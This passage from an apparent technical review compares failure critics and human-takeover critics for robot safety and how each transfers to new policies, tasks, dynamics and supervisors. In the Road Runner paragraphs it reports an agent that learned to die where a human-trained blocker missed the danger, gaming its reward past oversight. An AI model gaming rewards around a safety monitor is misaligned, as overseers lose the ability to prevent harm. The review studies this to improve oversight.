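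Restoring a saved state in the simulator saves time because nobody has to wait for something to go wrong. However, the starting moments were random, so the data include examples of how to recover but don't indicate when a person would have stepped in. They therefore can't be used to train a takeover critic.

The timing of takeovers may matter more than the number of samples collected. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes a way to train a driving system in which software decides when an expert program takes over. A rival method collected about three times as many samples but performed worse, and giving it the better expert program did not help. This may be because frequent, early takeovers kept the car out of the dangerous situations in which it most needed correcting, but that is still a hypothesis. In runs that ended in a collision, 82 per cent of the new method's takeover triggers came at an appropriate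 time, compared with 51 per cent for the strongest alternative. The study involved no human supervisor.

### The missing direct comparison

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a failure critic and a takeover critic on equal amounts of data from the same robot. Some studies come close, but each changes something besides the label.

In Li, Peng and Zhou's simulated driving experiments, the car that learned from human takeovers had about 30 safety violations during training, while an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward shaped for safety had about 2,768. This is strong evidence that supervision reduces failures during training, but the person prevented many of them directly, regardless of what the car had learned. The two agents also used different amounts of data, and the reinforcement learning agent had no failure critic.

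The June study includes a failure predictor and a stall detector on the same arm. The failure predictor left more work for the operator than the stall detector did, but the two systems differed in their recovery policies as well as their labels. The failure predictor was also an image classifier rather than the world model Li, Lei and colleagues had used, and it often missed failures with little visible effect. The stall detector learned from estimated progress, so it was not a takeover critic.

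A student project by Chen, Chen and Yang (2022), *Interactive Learning on Safe Navigation in Cluster Dynamic Environments*, compares human interventions with a safety controller in a two-dimensional navigation task. In the main environment, with 50 moving obstacles, the robot reached its goal in 10 per cent of tests after learning from interventions, 17 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning and 100 per cent with the controller. This result deserves little weight here. The controller calculated safe actions from known equations of motion and learned nothing from failures. The simulation paused automatically for each intervention, so the person did not decide when to intervene. The person could see the whole map, while the robot detected only the three nearest obstacles. Each method had only three training runs.

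A better experiment could use a simulator that saves its state at every takeover. The engineer would train one critic on the takeovers and another on the outcomes when the same runs continue without a takeover, then test how well each predicts failures in new unsupervised runs. The engineer would also have to choose whether to match the critics' training data by number of episodes or by number of positive labels. At the rates in the earlier example, 20,000 episodes provide 100 positive labels for the takeover critic and about two for the failure critic.

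## Whether a critic holds for a new policy, task or supervisor

Engineers rarely use a critic under exactly the conditions that produced its training data. The policy improves, the robot gets a new task, a motor wears out, or a different person supervises it. Each of these changes affects a different part of the recursion:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

A new policy changes the next action a′, and new dynamics, such as a slippery floor or a weak motor, change the next state s′. The label c keeps its meaning for a failure critic as long as the definition of failure stays the same, but for a takeover critic its meaning depends on the supervisor.

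The task's reward does not appear in the equation, so a new task affects a failure critic only through the policy, unless it also changes what counts as a failure. For example, letting go of an object is a failure for a robot that must carry it, but not for one that must throw it in a bin. A supervisor usually judges the robot with the task in mind, so a new task can change when the supervisor takes over, even if the robot moves exactly as before.

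The table shows the true undiscounted probabilities for a robot that moves on from cell 2 of the corridor. A critic trained before the change would still give the values in the first row.

| Change | Chance of falling | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| New policy, which turns back safely at cell 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| New task, for which the supervisor reacts only to a fall | 0.25 | 0.25 |
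| Slippery floor, with a 0.8 chance of moving nearer | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| New supervisor, who takes over at cell 2 | 0.25 | 1 |

With the new policy, the takeover critic still predicts takeovers correctly, but those takeovers no longer indicate danger. The supervisor steps in at cell 1 before the robot can turn back, so the critic's estimate will stay the same until the supervisor trusts the robot enough to wait.

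The failure critic overestimates the new policy's risk at cell 2, but its estimate of a 0.5 risk for one more step forward from cell 1 would still be correct, because no later action affects that fall. A failure critic's estimates therefore remain most accurate after a change of policy when the failure is close.

If the failure critic was trained on supervised runs, its estimates also become outdated when the supervisor changes, because they reflect the old supervisor's rescues.

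### A new policy

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a blocker trained on a person's supervision of one agent learning Pong would work with other agents. These included agents with different networks or training settings, one that used another learning algorithm, and one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker prevented every catastrophe, and the agents still mastered the game.

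Pong was an easy case because the forbidden zone looks the same whichever agent moves the paddle. The blocker also classifies only the current action, so its estimate does not depend on the next action, a′. A new policy could change which situations came up, but not which actions should be blocked in them.

In Road Runner, an early version of the blocker kept deaths rare at first, but after 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to die at a moment that let it replay the first level and score more points. It died in the top right corner of the screen, where the blocker failed to recognise the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker, which cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

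Dying earned points, so training shifted the agent's policy towards actions that got past the blocker. Any critic can have this problem if the task rewards something whose danger the critic underestimates.

Another weakness of takeover labels is that they cover only the mistakes the supervised policy made. Suppose a robot must grasp a cup, carry it and pour from it, and each takeover ends the run. An early policy has a 30 per cent chance of getting through each stage without a takeover. Of 100 runs, 70 end during the grasp, 21 while carrying and about 6 while pouring. A later policy has a 95 per cent chance of getting through each of the first two stages and a 70 per cent chance of getting through pouring. Of 100 runs, about 10 end before pouring and 27 during it.

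Pouring accounted for 6 per cent of takeovers with the early policy and 74 per cent with the later one. The training data for a critic trained on the early policy therefore includes many bad grasps but very little bad pouring. If the supervisor hands back control after each takeover, the early policy will reach the pouring stage more often, but from positions that a person has set up.

In Pong, labels also take much longer to collect once a policy has improved. About one observation in 166 was a catastrophe at the start of training, compared with about one in 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid them. Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days of human labour instead of about four hours.

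In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) train a classifier for each task to recognise the moments before a takeover. After each round of 100 runs per task, they train it further on that round's takeovers, so that it keeps up with the improving policy and the operators' current view of risk.

From the second round on, a person watches only when the system asks for help. If the classifier misses a danger, the person may not take over, which leaves no label to correct the mistake. The system therefore also asks for help when the camera images look unfamiliar. In a simulated task with a coffee mug, the classifier's alarms scored 87.0 per cent for agreement with an operator's takeovers, and 99.4 per cent when combined with the check for unfamiliar images.

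### A new task

Srinivasan and colleagues designed their algorithm, SQRL, to reuse a failure critic on a new task. The robot first practises an easy task where failures do little harm, for example in a simulator or at low speed. It then learns a harder task, using the critic to help avoid failures.

During pretraining, the policy and the critic learn together. Data from reckless early policies could make the critic too pessimistic, so it learns from a small memory of recent runs in which it was already filtering the robot's actions. In these runs, the robot favors actions with an estimated risk just below the threshold, because they give the most information about where the boundary lies.

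The filter sets the probability of risky actions to zero and rescales the rest:

filtered π(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, otherwise 0

Suppose the policy moves forward with probability 0.6, left with 0.3 and back with 0.1, and the estimated risks are 0.25, 0.08 and 0.02. With ε = 0.1, the filter removes the forward move, and the robot goes left with probability 0.75 and back with 0.25. In practice, the robot samples several actions and discards those with an estimated risk above ε. If all are discarded, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, so SQRL needs no recovery policy.

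In the new task, the filter stays in place and the policy also trains to maximise

reward + α · randomness + ν · (ε − Q(s, a))

The α term encourages the robot to try varied actions. The weight ν rises automatically while the estimated risk is above ε. The last term therefore trains the policy to propose actions that the filter would allow.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of failure stays at or below ε for every policy during training on the new task, under four conditions:

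- The critic is exact for every state and action the robot has experienced.
- An action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above ε.
- The pretraining data cover all the states and actions that occur in the new task.
- Every safe state has an action that can lead to another safe state.

The proof depends on the last step before a failure. If every directly dangerous action has a risk above ε, an exact critic with little discounting rejects all of them, so it doesn't matter that the new policy would have behaved differently after taking one.

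The researchers assume these conditions only for the proof, and real tasks can easily violate them. For example, small risks can build up. If each step carries a 1 per cent chance of a fall, a critic with SQRL's default discount of 0.7 estimates a risk of about 0.02, well below the default threshold of 0.1, yet the robot would fall in more than 99 per cent of 500-step episodes. Coverage is also difficult, since a new task often takes a robot to places it has never been. And because the exact critic describes risk under the pretraining dynamics, the proof doesn't cover a different floor or motor.

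SQRL was tested in simulation. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time during training with SQRL's critic, and about three times as often without it. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the fall rate with SQRL was 1 per cent.

In one test of SQRL, a robot hand that had practised quarter turns of a cube had to turn it 50% further. It dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, but did worse at the task than a hand trained without the critic. The researchers think the critic was too cautious. With the walking robot, continuing to train the critic significantly increased reward in the new task by making the critic less overcautious. The critic was therefore useful from the start but still needed new data.

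In these experiments, the robot and the type of failure stayed the same, and the new tasks were close to the old ones. *SAFE* (2025) covers a wider range of tasks. It describes a failure detector for vision-language-action models. The detector receives the model's internal features, the numbers from its last layer before it outputs an action. In the simpler version, a small network g turns the features e at each step into a number, and the failure score is a running total:

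score at step t = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The training label records only whether the whole run succeeded. The researchers trained the detector on some tasks and tested it on others, with no further training. The table shows averages over four combinations of model and simulator. Each figure is the chance, in per cent, that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, so 50 is guesswork.

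| Detector | Tasks in the training data | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simple network | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 82.3 | 77.0 |
| Distance to similar recorded examples | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| Distance that allows for how the examples vary | 80.3 | 67.5 |

All four detectors perform about equally well on familiar tasks, so a good result there is weak evidence of how a detector will do on new ones. Individual results also differ from the averages. With one model, the simple network's score fell from 90.1 on familiar tasks to 80.4 on unseen ones. In tests on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, three of them unseen, the simple network again did best.

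SAFE detects task failures, which may be harmless, so it is not strictly a safety critic. In two examples from the real arm, it raised the alarm only after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped. Its features come from the model that controls the robot, so a new model would probably need a new detector. The researchers did not test transfer to other robots or from simulation to reality.

No one seems to have published a test of a takeover predictor on unseen robot tasks. Liu and colleagues share a model of the robot's surroundings across tasks but train a separate takeover classifier for each one. Yin and colleagues did not test their robot hand on new objects or layouts, and Kahn and colleagues ran their sidewalk robot in new places but on the same task. Researchers could adapt SAFE's method by using takeovers as labels and holding out whole tasks. This would show whether takeovers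 can be predicted on new tasks as well as failures can.

### New dynamics or a new machine

If a robot's leg loses power, hitting the ground is still a failure, but different movements now lead to it. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, train a failure critic to adapt quickly to such changes. They start from failure data collected under several different dynamics, such as logs from earlier robots, and look for network parameters ψ that need only a little further training to suit any of them. For each training environment i, they take one trial step that reduces the error L in the recursion:

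ψᵢ = ψ − α · ∇Lᵢ(ψ)

where ∇Lᵢ(ψ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest and α is the size of the step. They then adjust ψ to reduce the total of Lᵢ(ψᵢ), the errors after the trial steps. The result may be a mediocre critic for every training environment, but it is a good starting point for a new one.

When the dynamics change, the critic trains briefly on a small dataset from the new environment. The same dataset is used to train a recovery policy, and the robot then learns its task with Recovery RL. Luo and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks.

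| Task | What changes | Steps in each training dataset | Steps from the new environment | Violations among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | Response to commands | 10,000 | about 100 | 15 |
| Navigation 2 | Response to commands | 10,000 | 200 | 36 |
| Balancing a pole | Length of the pole | about 20,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Two-legged runner | A joint loses power | about 400,000 | 40,000 | 2,400 |
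| Four-legged runner | A joint loses power | about 400,000 | 40,000 | 11,200 |

The method committed up to half as many violations as earlier algorithms while earning similar rewards. Its advantage was clearest with the two runners. In navigation, a critic trained on all the data together did nearly as well, probably because the change in dynamics hardly affected which behaviour was safe. The method also did better than that critic when joints lost only part of their power, although the training data contained only complete losses.

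The adapted critic starts out pessimistic and becomes less so as the robot gains experience. The researchers say this is because most of the data are violations, but by their own counts violations make up only about 4 to 28 per cent of the steps in each training dataset. A better explanation may be that the policies that collected the data did not take danger into account.

Adapting the critic still required failures on the changed machine. With the two-legged runner, a quarter of the new data (10 episodes) was enough, but performance worsened with an eighth. The table overstates the number of separate accidents, because the runners' episodes continued after a violation and a robot on the ground can add another violation at every step. Even so, a company may not want a damaged robot to fall repeatedly so that its critic can adapt.

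Srinivasan and colleagues also tested SQRL under changed dynamics. They increased the friction of the walking robot's feet by 25 per cent and report that the method still worked, although their proof doesn't cover the change.

No comparable experiment seems to exist for a takeover critic. The new dynamics would affect where the robot goes, and the supervisor may not know the machine yet. For example, someone used to a robot with good brakes may step in too late when the brakes are worn. Takeovers from the first few days might therefore be a poor guide to later ones.

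### A new supervisor

Yin and colleagues warn that their takeover predictor reflects the operator's threshold and habits, so it may need recalibration for someone much more or less cautious. They had only one operator, so they could not measure the size of this effect.

The most direct evidence comes from software agents that browse the web. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 400 tasks that 20 people completed with an agent's help. They divided the people into four groups by how often, how much and how late they stepped in, and by whether they handed back control. One group almost never intervened. For each of the other three, they fine-tuned a language model to predict interventions, then tested it on all three groups.

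Each model generally did best on the group it was trained on. The exception was a group of people who rarely intervened and, when they did, usually finished the task themselves. The model trained on a group that frequently intervened did better on them, perhaps because their own data contained only 11 steps with an intervention. For a supervisor who rarely intervenes, a model trained on someone else's data may therefore work better than one trained on their own.

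This is modest evidence about safety critics, because people also stepped in to express preferences, such as for a brand of toothpaste, and the same people and tasks could appear in both training and testing. The predictions were also weak. The best model in the main comparison was right about 85.3 per cent of steps, the same as a rule that always predicts no intervention, though it identified some interventions.

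Guo and colleagues left out the group that almost never intervened, since it gave them nothing to predict. Training a safety critic on a supervisor like that would do the most harm. The critic would learn that hardly anything leads to a takeover, and a controller that relied on it would block almost nothing.

Studies with robots suggest that people may respond to similar cues but differ in how long they wait before intervening. In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, experience affected where people redirected the robot, but the situation mattered more (effect sizes of 0.07 and 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1). In *Q-OIL*, stalls were linked to takeovers for all eight participants and in every task.

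Recalibrating the critic for a new operator could be fairly simple if that person's odds of taking over differ from the old operator's by the same factor in every situation. An engineer could estimate the factor by asking the new operator to watch old recordings and mark when they would take over. If the factor is three, a predicted takeover probability of 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4, becomes odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of about 0.43. This correction fails if the new operator is more nervous than the old one near glass but more relaxed near walls.

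It also matters whether the new supervisor is more or less cautious than the old one. A critic trained with a relaxed supervisor, who takes over at cell 1, has data from all three cells, so it can be adjusted for someone who takes over at cell 2. A critic trained with the nervous supervisor has no data about continuing from cell 2, because no robot ever did. Recalibration can't supply that data, so an engineer who expects several supervisors should probably collect labels from the most relaxed one who is still safe.

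Some researchers fit the model to the supervisor from the start. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) uses separate models of intervention for novices and experts, based on data from 27 people. In a later user study, the average predicted benefit of an intervention was 0.63 and the average actual benefit was 0.65. These close averages don't show that the predictions were right for each person, and "benefit" here means help with the task, not safety.

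In *MILE* (2025), ten people could take over from a real robot whenever they liked, with no instructions about how often. MILE's intervention model predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. This suggests that a model can predict when a supervisor will take over even if the supervisor follows no written rule, but the experiment did not test whether a model of one person works for another.

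### Dangers that nobody listed

A failure critic avoids most of these problems. A fixed definition of failure also makes policies easier to compare: if the failure rate halves, the robot has become safer by that definition, whereas the takeover rate can halve because the supervisor has become less careful.

But the definition of failure can be incomplete. Suppose an engineer has listed collisions and dropped objects as failures, and a kitchen robot reaches across a lit gas ring with a paper towel. A person would step in at once, but no sensor records a failure until something burns. Saunders and colleagues deliberately gave no formal definition of a catastrophe and let the human overseer decide what was unacceptable.

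The person has this advantage, but a critic trained on their takeovers has only part of it. Once the critic replaces the supervisor, what it counts as dangerous is fixed too. It may flag another gas ring, but it will flag a candle only if the network treats the two as similar. To keep the advantage when the robot moves to a new kitchen, somebody has to go on watching, at least for a while.

A written definition is also easier to extend. If the logs contain camera images, the engineer can add paper near a flame to the list of failures, relabel the old runs and retrain the failure critic without running the robot again. To add the same hazard to a takeover critic, a supervisor would have to watch the recordings and say where they would now step in.
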